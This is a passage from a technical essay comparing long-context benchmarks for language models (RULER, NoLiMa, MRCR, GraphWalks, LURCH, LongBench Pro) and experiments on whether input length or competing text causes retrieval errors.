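| GPT-4.1 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 88.8 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.5 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 65.3 |

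With the first version's mark of 85.6% (borrowed here only as an illustration), GPT-4.1 passes at 32K, 64K and 128K and fails at 256K, so its effective length is 128K. The same steps with other marks give the following lengths:

| Pass mark | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 32K | under 32K | under 32K |
| 85.6% | 128K | 32K | under 32K |
| 85% | 128K | 128K | under 32K |
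| 80% | 256K | 256K | 64K |

Lowering the threshold from 85.6% to 85% quadruples Gemini's effective length, because two of its scores are 85.5%. Comparisons of effective length should therefore take the underlying scores into account.

The tested lengths also double at each step, so "128K" means only that the model's score fell below 85.6% somewhere between 128K and 256K tokens. If GPT-4.1's score falls linearly with each doubling, it crosses that threshold at roughly 146,000 tokens.

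Scores can rise again as inputs get longer. GPT-4.1 scored 74.5% at about half a million tokens and 75.2% at one million. With a pass mark of 75%, its longest passing input is one million tokens, although it fails at half that length. A stricter definition that also required a pass at every shorter length would give 256K tokens.

### NoLiMa and the missing words

Kamradt's needle and his question both contain the phrase "thing to do in San Francisco", so a model can find the needle by matching words, much as a word processor's search function would. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles that share almost no words with their questions.

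One needle is a sentence saying that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must connect the opera house with Dresden. A harder version asks about the state of Saxony instead, so the model must also connect Dresden with Saxony. The haystacks are made of book fragments, from which the researchers removed passages that might mislead the model or offer another answer. They placed each needle at 26 depths and ran 7,540 tests per model at each length.

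Modarressi and colleagues measure each model's base score on texts of up to 1K tokens and define its effective length as the longest tested input on which it keeps at least 85% of that score. GPT-4o's base score was 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored 81.6% at 16K, below the threshold, so its effective length is 8K. Its score fell to 69.7% at 32K and 56.0% at 128K, its full context window.

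GPT-4o was one of the best models on NoLiMa. Ten of the twelve models in the original group had lost more than half of their base score by 32K tokens. Among the models that Modarressi and colleagues added later, GPT-4.1 had an effective length of 16K tokens, compared with a claimed one million, and Llama 4 Scout had an effective length of only 1K, compared with a claimed ten million.

Four of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested in 2024 also took NoLiMa:

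| Model | Effective length in RULER | Effective length in NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | over 128K | 2K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64K | 2K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 1K |
| Command R+ | 32K | under 1K |

This gap comes from the tasks themselves, not the different pass marks. If RULER's pass mark were 85% of each model's score at 4K, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B would keep the same effective lengths, and the other two models would rise to 64K.

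Modarressi and colleagues suggest that attention has more difficulty in a long text when no matching words point to the evidence. The attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose one token of evidence has a score of s and each of N filler tokens has a score of zero. The evidence then receives a weight of

e^s / (e^s + N)

With a strong match, say s = 12, the weight is 0.99 among 1,000 filler tokens and 0.84 among 32,000. With a weaker association, say s = 8, it falls from 0.75 to 0.09 over the same range. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real models have many attention operations and can partly make up for the lost weight.

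Two further experiments fit the explanation. When the question repeated the needle's own words, Llama 3.3 70B found the answer nearly every time, even at 32K tokens. When an irrelevant sentence elsewhere in the text contained the question's key word, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8K to 1K tokens.

Written reasoning helped, but less on longer texts. On the ten hardest pairs of needle and question, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4K, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32K. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason before it answers, scored 100% on short texts but 58.5% at 32K.

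The base score is NoLiMa's main advantage for the comparison with organizations. In a short text, GPT-4o correctly used the location of the Semper Opera House to draw the conclusion, so a lack of knowledge or skill doesn't explain its failures in longer texts. Nothing was lost in a handoff either, because the needle was still in the window. Attention loss is the remaining candidate, although the screened book fragments contained little that resembled the evidence.

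However, a pass mark based on each model's own base score can mislead comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an effective length of 4K and Llama 3.3 70B only 2K, yet Llama scored about ten points or more higher at 8K, 16K and 32K. Llama's base score was higher, so its pass mark was too. In NVIDIA's figures, GPT-4.1 is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash under the fixed mark of 85.6%, but the order reverses under a mark relative to each model's score at 8K. Gemini then has an effective length of about half a million tokens, and GPT-4.1 only 256K.

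A model also gets credit on NoLiMa for the right name regardless of how it arrived at it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version with inputs of up to one million characters, where the model must both answer and cite the needle. Some of the texts contain a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, so a model cannot rely on its training alone.

### Finding a sentence and using a document

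*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER "largely saturated for frontier models", meaning their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another.

RULER leaves much of an agent's work untested. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) points out that no RULER task includes a second interaction, a change to an earlier fact or memory that persists beyond the prompt. A model can therefore pass at 128K tokens and still be unable to recall, after a restart, what its user said the day before.

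*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that a needle is easier to find when it is unrelated to the text around it. Claude 2.1 shows that a model can also be less likely to rely on such a needle in its answer. The paper instead tests models on pairs of nearly identical claims about a novel, one true and one false, written by people who had read the book. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing yields 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%, and no open model did better than chance, although some had done well on needle tests.

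*HELMET* provides the broadest evidence. It tested 59 models on seven kinds of task, including summarizing, answering questions about long documents and writing answers with citations, and found that needle scores did not reliably predict results on the practical tasks. Most models found the needle perfectly, but open models fell well behind closed ones when a task required reasoning over the full text or following complex instructions, and the gap widened with length. Scores on answering questions from retrieved passages were a better predictor. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, similarly uses RULER's two question-answering tasks and none of its needle tasks.

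Simple tests can still be useful while models are weak. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that RULER and HELMET scores correlated closely in models early in training. The comparison left out the HELMET tasks that require long written answers, which may have made the agreement look stronger than it was. A model that cannot find a sentence will also do badly at most work with documents, so a needle test can identify poor models. Once nearly every model finds the sentence, the score no longer shows which of them can use the document.

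## Million-token models on the harder tests of 2026

By the end of 2026, context windows of one million tokens were common. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model GLM-5.3 among those with windows of up to that size. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) gives the same figure for the model Anthropic released on 9 November.

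Developers of million-token models now report results on tests that are harder than finding one hidden sentence. Some tests require the model to tell near-duplicates apart, and others require it to use what it found in one place to know what to look for next.

### Eight identical requests

OpenAI's MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell near-duplicates apart. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing and receives them. Some of the requests are identical. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about lighthouses eight times, among many other requests, such as a story about lighthouses or a poem about ferries. At the end, the user asks for the sixth poem about lighthouses, and the model has to reproduce it word for word.

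All eight requests use the same words, so the model can't identify the right poem by matching words alone. It must also keep track of the order of the requests. The grader measures how closely the reply matches the correct poem, so a model that copies the wrong one still earns a little credit. The average score therefore slightly overstates how often the model chose correctly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, gives these scores in percent:

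| Length of input | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256K to 512K tokens | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512K to 1M tokens | 73.8 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, lost almost 18 points between the shorter and the longer inputs, while Astra lost fewer than four. On the longer inputs, Astra missed a perfect score by about a seventh as many points as Sol. These are the best scores across all reasoning-time settings, so a user who chooses a faster setting may get worse results. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models.

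Errors on this test are almost purely failures of attention. The model has to pick the right poem out from seven others, but the poem is in the window and copying it takes no special skill. Astra now makes almost none of these errors. However, the test has eight identical requests at every conversation length, whereas a real archive of mail or contracts usually gains near-duplicates as it grows.

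### Following links through a graph

GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, fills the context with a list of links between randomly named points. Suppose the list contains these six links, in this order:

A → D, B → A, A → F, D → C, F → C, F → G

One kind of question asks for the parents of a point, meaning every point that links directly to it. The parents of C are D and F. The other kind asks for a breadth-first search (BFS), in which the model starts at one point and returns the points it reaches after a given number of steps. From A, the first step leads to D and F, and the second leads to C and G, which are the answer for two steps.

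The model must find that A leads to D before it can look for links that start at D. In a million-token list, the link from A to D and the next link may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, and all the other lines look much like them.

The score, called F1, falls when a reply misses points or includes wrong ones. It is twice the number of correct points in the reply, divided by the total number of points in the reply and the true answer. If the true answer has ten points and the model returns nine, of which eight are correct, the score is 16/19, or 84%.

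The website Agentpedia reports the following F1 scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

| Task and length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256K tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| BFS, 1M tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Parents, 1M tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |

Anthropic averaged the Mythos results over five trials at the highest effort setting, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that lists the same BFS scores at one million tokens. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to all users (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

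At one million tokens, Mythos 5 found nearly all the parents of a node but scored 18 points lower when it had to follow a chain. Some of that gap is expected, because small misses add up along a chain. A model that finds each link 97.5% of the time would complete about 95% of two-step routes, 90% of four-step routes and 80% of nine-step routes. This calculation is rough because F1 isn't a probability, but missed links alone don't explain the whole gap unless the searches were long. The model may also lose track of its intermediate results, for example by counting a node it reached one step too early.

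BFS also shows the most visible drop in these models' scores as length grows. Between 256K and one million tokens, Mythos 5 lost about 12 points and Opus 4.8 lost about 18. The task is the same at both lengths, so a lack of skill can't explain the drop by itself, although a larger graph may also have longer answers.

### Windows of four and ten million tokens

A few smaller companies advertise windows well beyond one million tokens and support the claim mainly with RULER scores. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens, the full length of Savant's window. Pokee reports 93.3% at ten million for Pokee-Isaac 28B. Both scores exceed RULER's original pass mark of 85.6%, so on that test each model's effective length equals its nominal length.

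Savant scored lower on tests that depend less on retrieval. It reached 84.5% on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across several long documents, and 68% on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words. Those questions are hard for reasons other than length, so the 68% doesn't measure how much length lowers accuracy. But it suggests that a high RULER score at four million tokens is a poor guide to how well a model will answer questions about real documents, many of which are far shorter.

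Savant uses sparse attention, in which each token connects to only part of the context, and Subquadratic states that the computation per token stays the same at any length. The model starts replying after about 10 seconds with one million tokens of input and 45 seconds with four million, so the wait grows roughly in proportion to the input. If the computation per token is fixed, the model has to leave out more connections as the input grows, which makes it more like Simon's overloaded official than a model with full attention is.

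Mirendil (2026), which builds tools for AI research, announced the longest window for agents' work records. Its model Fern holds up to ten million tokens, "enough for days of an agent's work". That is nearly half a million lines of code, or dozens of complete records of agents' tasks, according to the Chinese news report *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). In late October, Mirendil had not yet opened the first version to the public. It had used RULER to confirm that the window basically worked and planned to publish fuller results.

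If an agent could use all of such a window, it could work for days without compacting its history into a summary. That history would contain superseded plans, repeated test results and instructions that the user later changed. The agent would have to know which of them still apply, and RULER does not test for this.

### Scope, dispersion and depth

MRCR, GraphWalks and RULER all use artificial inputs. To find out what makes questions about real texts difficult, Qin and colleagues built LURCH, a collection of 6,550 questions with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without seeing the text. The final collection includes questions from 17 of those sources, but about 70% come from just three, which cover company reports, Wikipedia articles, and counts or comparisons across scientific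 papers.

Qin and colleagues needed to locate the evidence for every question. Some sources had already marked it. For the others, a model picked out passages that might help, and the researchers kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly three times out of three from those passages alone. A current model can therefore answer these questions when given only the evidence. This check is weaker than NoLiMa's base score, because Gemini 3.7 Flash was not one of the models later tested.

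Qin and colleagues describe each question by three properties in addition to length. Evidence scope is the share of the context that is evidence. If the context has L tokens and S of them are evidence, then

Scope = S / L

Evidence dispersion measures how far apart the evidence lies. Let H be the number of tokens from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

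Dispersion is the amount of non-evidence text between the first and last pieces of evidence, divided by the total amount of non-evidence text in the context. It is 0 when the evidence forms one block, and 1 when the evidence starts at the first token of the context and ends at the last.

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. One of the questions is "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?" The model has to look up two release years, and because neither lookup depends on the other, both are at depth one. Comparing the years needs both results, so the question has a depth of two. A third film would add another lookup, but the depth would still be two.

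Suppose the context for this question has 100,000 tokens, with the passage on one film at tokens 10,000 to 10,199 and the passage on the other at tokens 60,000 to 60,199. The evidence totals 400 tokens, so the scope is 0.4%. Of the 99,600 tokens of other text, 49,800 lie between the two passages, so the dispersion is 0.5. If the second passage started only 100 tokens after the end of the first, the dispersion would be about 0.001, while the length, scope and depth would stay the same.

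LURCH's dispersion formula depends on the positions of the outermost pieces of evidence and the total amount of evidence, but not on the number of pieces. Two passages at opposite ends of a book have a dispersion of 1, and so do fifty passages spread evenly through it. If the number of separate searches matters more than the distance between passages, as the LongPiBench results on scattered rows suggested, the formula would miss most of the effect.

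In the typical LURCH question, evidence makes up only 0.66% of the context. Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block, and 65% need at least two dependent steps. The number of dependent steps, or depth, is the least certain of the three measures. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each reconstructed the reasoning from evidence to answer, and they agreed on the depth for only 65.6% of the questions. The researchers used Gemini's reconstructions after two people had compared both models' reconstructions for 40 questions.

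### How much each property costs

Four models answered every question three times: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Qin and colleagues then fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how the score varies with each property while the others stay the same:

expected score = σ(a_task + a_model + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3 + b_4 x_4)

The four x values are the length, scope, dispersion and depth of the question, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The two constants account for differences in task difficulty and model ability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between zero and one.

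The coefficient for scope is −0.21, so a one-standard-deviation increase in scope lowers an expected score of 85% to about 82%. The coefficients for length and depth are about half as large, at −0.11 and −0.10.

The table below gives the changes in percentage points. The first column of numbers compares questions at the 75th percentile of a property with those at the 25th percentile within the same task. The other two columns show how much the same increase in length lowers performance when the property is low and when it is high.

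| Property | Change in score from low to high | Cost of length when the property is low | Cost of length when it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.66 | | |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

At a given length, models scored lower on average on questions with more evidence, more scattered evidence or longer chains of reasoning, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the three results. The size of the change varied by model. For longer chains of reasoning, it ranged from −2.78 points for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, to −0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with more evidence.

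Qin and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed and stays relatively stable when it is localized. The direction is well supported, but "sharply" is too strong, because performance fell by 2.01 points with dispersed evidence compared with 1.13 points with localized evidence. For depth, the difference between 1.16 and 1.82 could be due to chance.

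The contrast was clearer in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its estimated score rose by 0.64 points in longer contexts when the evidence was localized, but fell by 0.85 when the evidence was dispersed. Longer text alone does not seem to lower this model's score at these lengths.

Scores drop further when a question makes several demands at once. Questions low in both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their task, while questions high in both scored 2.9 points below it. The 164 questions that were above the middle value on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average. Questions that were extreme on one property and unremarkable on the others scored 2.8 points below. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap, so it is uncertain which of these two groups is harder.

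Scores were lowest, at 8 points below average, on questions that combined scattered evidence with deep reasoning. Most of these questions came from SciTrek, the source with comparisons across scientific papers. When Qin and colleagues removed SciTrek, the extra penalty for deep reasoning over scattered evidence fell from 6.7 points to 0.8, so the finding may apply to only one kind of task.

All these results are associations, because nobody took the same question and moved its evidence apart or lengthened the text around it. The questions with scattered evidence are different questions about different documents, so they may be harder for other reasons. A longer annual report, for example, may come from a company with more complicated accounts. Qin and colleagues recommend an experiment that changes the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning fixed.

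The three properties also do little to predict which individual questions a model will get wrong. In a regression that already includes the task and the model, adding length improves predictions by less than 0.1%, and adding the three properties improves them by another 0.58%. The kind of task matters far more. For a user with a document of around 100,000 tokens, the task is a better guide to the risk of error than the document's length.

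### Realistic tasks and claimed lengths

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger group of 46 models. Its 1,500 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, are about real documents of six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The 25 kinds of task include finding contradictions in a text, putting events in order, checking a document against a rule, and keeping track of commitments in a long dialogue. Some tasks require only one part of the document, while others require evidence from all over it.

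Five models drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked and corrected them. In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct.

Effective length often fell short of the claimed length, and models performed differently in the two languages. The gap was smaller in stronger models but persisted in most. Training a model for long contexts improved its results more than making it larger did. Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly the models trained to use it, and asking other models to reason this way helped little or made their results worse.

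Chen and colleagues published these results in January 2026 and tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced, so the gap they found is better evidence about the models of 2025 than about Astra or Mythos 5. The documents also differ from one length to the next, as in LURCH, so part of any decline at longer lengths could come from harder documents. Since no document is much longer than 256,000 tokens, the test can show that a claim of one million tokens is too high but can't confirm it.

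### What holds at a million tokens

The table below gives the longest tested length at which each model passes, using pass marks of 90% and 75% for the MRCR and GraphWalks scores.

| Test | Model | Length at 90% | Length at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K | 512K |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 1M | 1M |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos 5 | 1M | 1M |
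| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | under 256K | 256K |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 256K | 1M |

The best models can now pick one item out of eight near-duplicates in a million tokens and collect nearly every line that mentions a given name. They are less reliable at following a chain of links across the same amount of text. For a user who needs nine correct results in ten, Mythos 5 is reliable enough at following such chains at 256K tokens but not at one million.

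LURCH and LongBench Pro do not test questions about real documents beyond 256,000 tokens. Within that range, the losses associated with length in LURCH are small. Extrapolating them linearly to a million tokens would be a mistake, because most of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on MRCR came in the second half of its window.

The 2026 scores fit Simon's account of scarce attention, since errors have nearly disappeared from the easier tasks but remain on the harder ones. However, those remaining errors are also becoming rarer. At one million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 11 points higher on BFS than Opus 4.8, and a few more gains of that size would make the remaining errors look like another engineering defect rather than an effect of scarce attention.

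GraphWalks cannot show whether those errors come from length or from competing text, because every line added to the list both lengthens the context and adds another link that resembles the ones the model needs.

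## Whether length or competing text causes the errors

Longer inputs usually contain more text that resembles the evidence, so either the length or the competing text could cause a drop in accuracy. Two experiments meant to separate these causes led to opposite conclusions. In one, models lost accuracy even when they could not attend to the added text. In the other, 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced a small model's accuracy, while statements that contradicted the evidence eliminated most of it.

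### Losses with the filler hidden

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. The four tasks were adding up three of fifty listed variables (VarSum), school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

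In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler. Yet its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. First they replaced the essays with whitespace. Next they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The masked tokens still took up positions, so the evidence stayed 30,000 positions away from the question. Finally they put unmasked whitespace before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

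| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | about 96 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | about 87 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | about 63 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

The second open model, Mistral 7B, lost between 7.9 and 34 points when the filler was masked. Masked tokens have an attention weight of zero, so they can't draw attention away from the evidence. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can lower performance.

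Two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, lost much less than Llama on most tasks. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o still added up the variables perfectly and lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on programming and 7.0 on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, lost 67.6 points on MMLU. However, the published figures for Claude are identical on two other tasks at every length, which suggests an error in the table.

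The copying test shows that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it, but not that the model used all of it when solving the problem. As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy the evidence and then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt is much shorter and also contains no distracting text, so the improvement fits either explanation.

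### Equal length, different content

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) kept the input length and the position of the evidence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was more sentences about secret codes, each for a noun chosen at random from a set of 51, so some gave the river a different code.

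Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four of them answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly at up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or above up to 32,000. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% by about 2,000 tokens. With competing filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11% to 21% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Sentences that contradicted the evidence caused nearly all the drop in scores. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the models scored 97% to 100% when no other sentence gave a code for the river, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Sentences about other nouns had little effect, even though their wording was otherwise the same.

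The lowest scores are hard to interpret. If a text gives the river two codes and doesn't mark either as correct, even a careful human reader would have to guess. The 32,000-token inputs contained about 50 rival codes on average, so low scores on them reflect the ambiguity of the question at least as much as distraction from the competing text.

Liu also measured attention directly. A transformer runs many attention operations side by side, called heads. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short input and recorded a*, the average share of their attention that went to the evidence. The loss on each longer input was

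loss = ln(p_short / p_long)

where the two p values are the probabilities the model gave to the correct code in the short and the long input. A loss of 1 means that the probability fell to 1/e, or 37%, of its former value.

Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length explained only 2% to 8%. The share of attention on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 in short inputs to 0.17–0.31 with competing filler. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until this share dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

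The comparison is somewhat biased against length. All 126,473 trials used inputs of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and this fourfold range left little chance for length to explain the variation. Results were similar between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, also a fourfold range, where attention explained about a third of the variation in two models and length explained 2% to 3%. In inputs without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

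The evidence is also correlational, because Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed. The retrieval results all come from one artificial task and from models of at most three billion parameters, far smaller than those people use for long documents.

### Why masking is a poor control

Liu repeated Du and colleagues' masking experiment on MMLU and found a similar effect. Two models, the larger with seven billion parameters, lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. But when Liu used the same method on the secret codes at 32,000 tokens, masking the neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. If length had caused the loss, accuracy should have fallen with the visible filler too.

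Liu attributes the damage to a gap in the positions. Masking leaves the position numbers unchanged, so the evidence may be at position 50 and the question at position 30,000, with no visible text in between. The model's training texts contain no such gaps. Du and colleagues' figures for Llama fit this explanation, since its performance fell more with masked filler than with visible whitespace on all four tasks, but Mistral's did so on only one.

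A gap in the positions can't explain Llama's losses of 7 to 20 points when the whitespace came before the evidence. But whitespace may not be neutral either. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B MMLU questions with 4,096 tokens of different fillers:

| Filler | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Here, thousands of spaces in a row harmed performance far more than ordinary words did. Such runs of spaces are presumably as rare in training texts as gaps in the positions.

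Du and colleagues' best evidence is therefore their first experiment, which used essays as filler. The essays were ordinary visible text, unrelated to the exam questions, and left no gap, yet Llama's MMLU score fell by 24 points. Liu has no result that counters this, because the MMLU tests with visible filler stop at 4,096 tokens. Liu accepts that length may still impair reasoning.

### Attention dilution in numbers

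The formula that illustrated NoLiMa's results can also include rivals. Suppose again that one token of evidence scores 12 and each of N neutral tokens scores 0, and add r rival tokens that match the question equally well and so score 12 too. The weight on the evidence is

a = e^12 / ((1 + r) e^12 + N)

where e^12 is about 162,755.

| Neutral tokens | Rivals | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
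| 32,000 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 32,000 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.14 |

One competing passage takes as much attention as about 163,000 neutral tokens. That agrees with Liu's finding that 32,000 tokens of neutral text are almost harmless while a single contradiction is very harmful. Length still matters, because going from 32,000 to one million neutral tokens reduces the weight on the evidence as much as adding six competing passages.

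A model can overcome dilution by matching the evidence more strongly. If the evidence's score rises from 12 to about 15.44, its weight among a million neutral tokens returns to 0.84. This doesn't work against a competing passage that matches equally well, because its score rises by the same amount and the evidence can never get more than half the attention. To favor the evidence, the model has to use some other difference between the two, such as a date.

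Giving the evidence the same attention weight also doesn't necessarily produce the same number of errors. Among a million neutral tokens, the evidence gets 0.14 of the attention, which is 163,000 times the weight of any other token. When a token for a wrong answer matches as strongly as the evidence, each gets 0.46.

Real text falls between these extremes. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) compared a repeated filler sentence with passages that were on the same topic as a question but didn't contain the answer. In the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that do most of the retrieval, a token from a related passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a filler token did.

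A longer input is also more likely to contain a close match by accident. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the scores of N competing passages as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The highest of these scores rises with N. To keep accuracy at a fixed level, the score of the evidence has to grow roughly as

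σ √(2 ln N)

Raising N from a thousand competitors to a million increases this requirement by about 41%. N includes only passages that can plausibly compete, so neutral filler adds little to it. In an archive where most documents concern the same business, N may grow almost as fast as the archive.

### Distractors that a careful reader can rule out

In Liu's tests, the sentences that caused the most errors made the question unanswerable. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers the more useful case, in which the text contains one right answer and several plausible wrong ones. Chroma makes a search database for AI programs, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

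Chroma distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are on the same topic as the evidence but don't answer the question. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the evidence was a sentence that recommended writing every week. The four distractors contained advice from a professor, advice from a high school classmate, the college classmate's worst advice, and advice from the college classmate that the author no longer thought was the best.

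A single distractor lowered performance, all four together lowered it further, and these drops grew as the input got longer. Length and competing text therefore seem to add to each other's effects. Some distractors also did more harm than others, and the classmate's worst advice and the high-school advice appeared most often in wrong answers.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often failed by replying that the text contained no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice.

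In another test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All of the models did much better with the short version. The full histories contained both irrelevant text and distractors, so this result doesn't show which of the two caused the difference.

One of Chroma's findings fits neither explanation, and Chroma does not know the cause. When it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, all 18 models did better on average, although the length and the sentences were the same.

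Ghaffari and colleagues held length fixed and found that content still affected accuracy. They gave models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked about one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated filler, but only 88.9% when they had the same format as the right one. GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 96.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Records about people with the same surname caused fewer errors than records with the same format, and Claude made no errors when the other records were of this kind.

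The content of the added text can have a modest effect. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models twenty passages, one of which held the answer. Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time when it saw only that passage, and 24.5% when the other nineteen were close competitors. Replacing fifteen of the competitors with less related passages of the same length raised this to 30.5%.

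The four competitors that remained may explain why so little of the loss was recovered. Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Google questions with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The model answered 87.0% correctly when the repeated sentence was the only filler, 72.5% when related passages made up a tenth of the filler, and 62.0% when they made up all of it. The first tenth accounted for more than half of the drop, so a developer who removes most of the competing passages may see little improvement.

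Two further tests support the role of content:

- *Back to the Question* used models that read images. *Back to the Question* (2026) reports that five extra black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average, while five random pictures of the same size lowered it by 13.3.
- *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes a test with up to 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a question. The harm to the correct answer's score stopped growing at about 50 tokens.

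### Questions that need several steps

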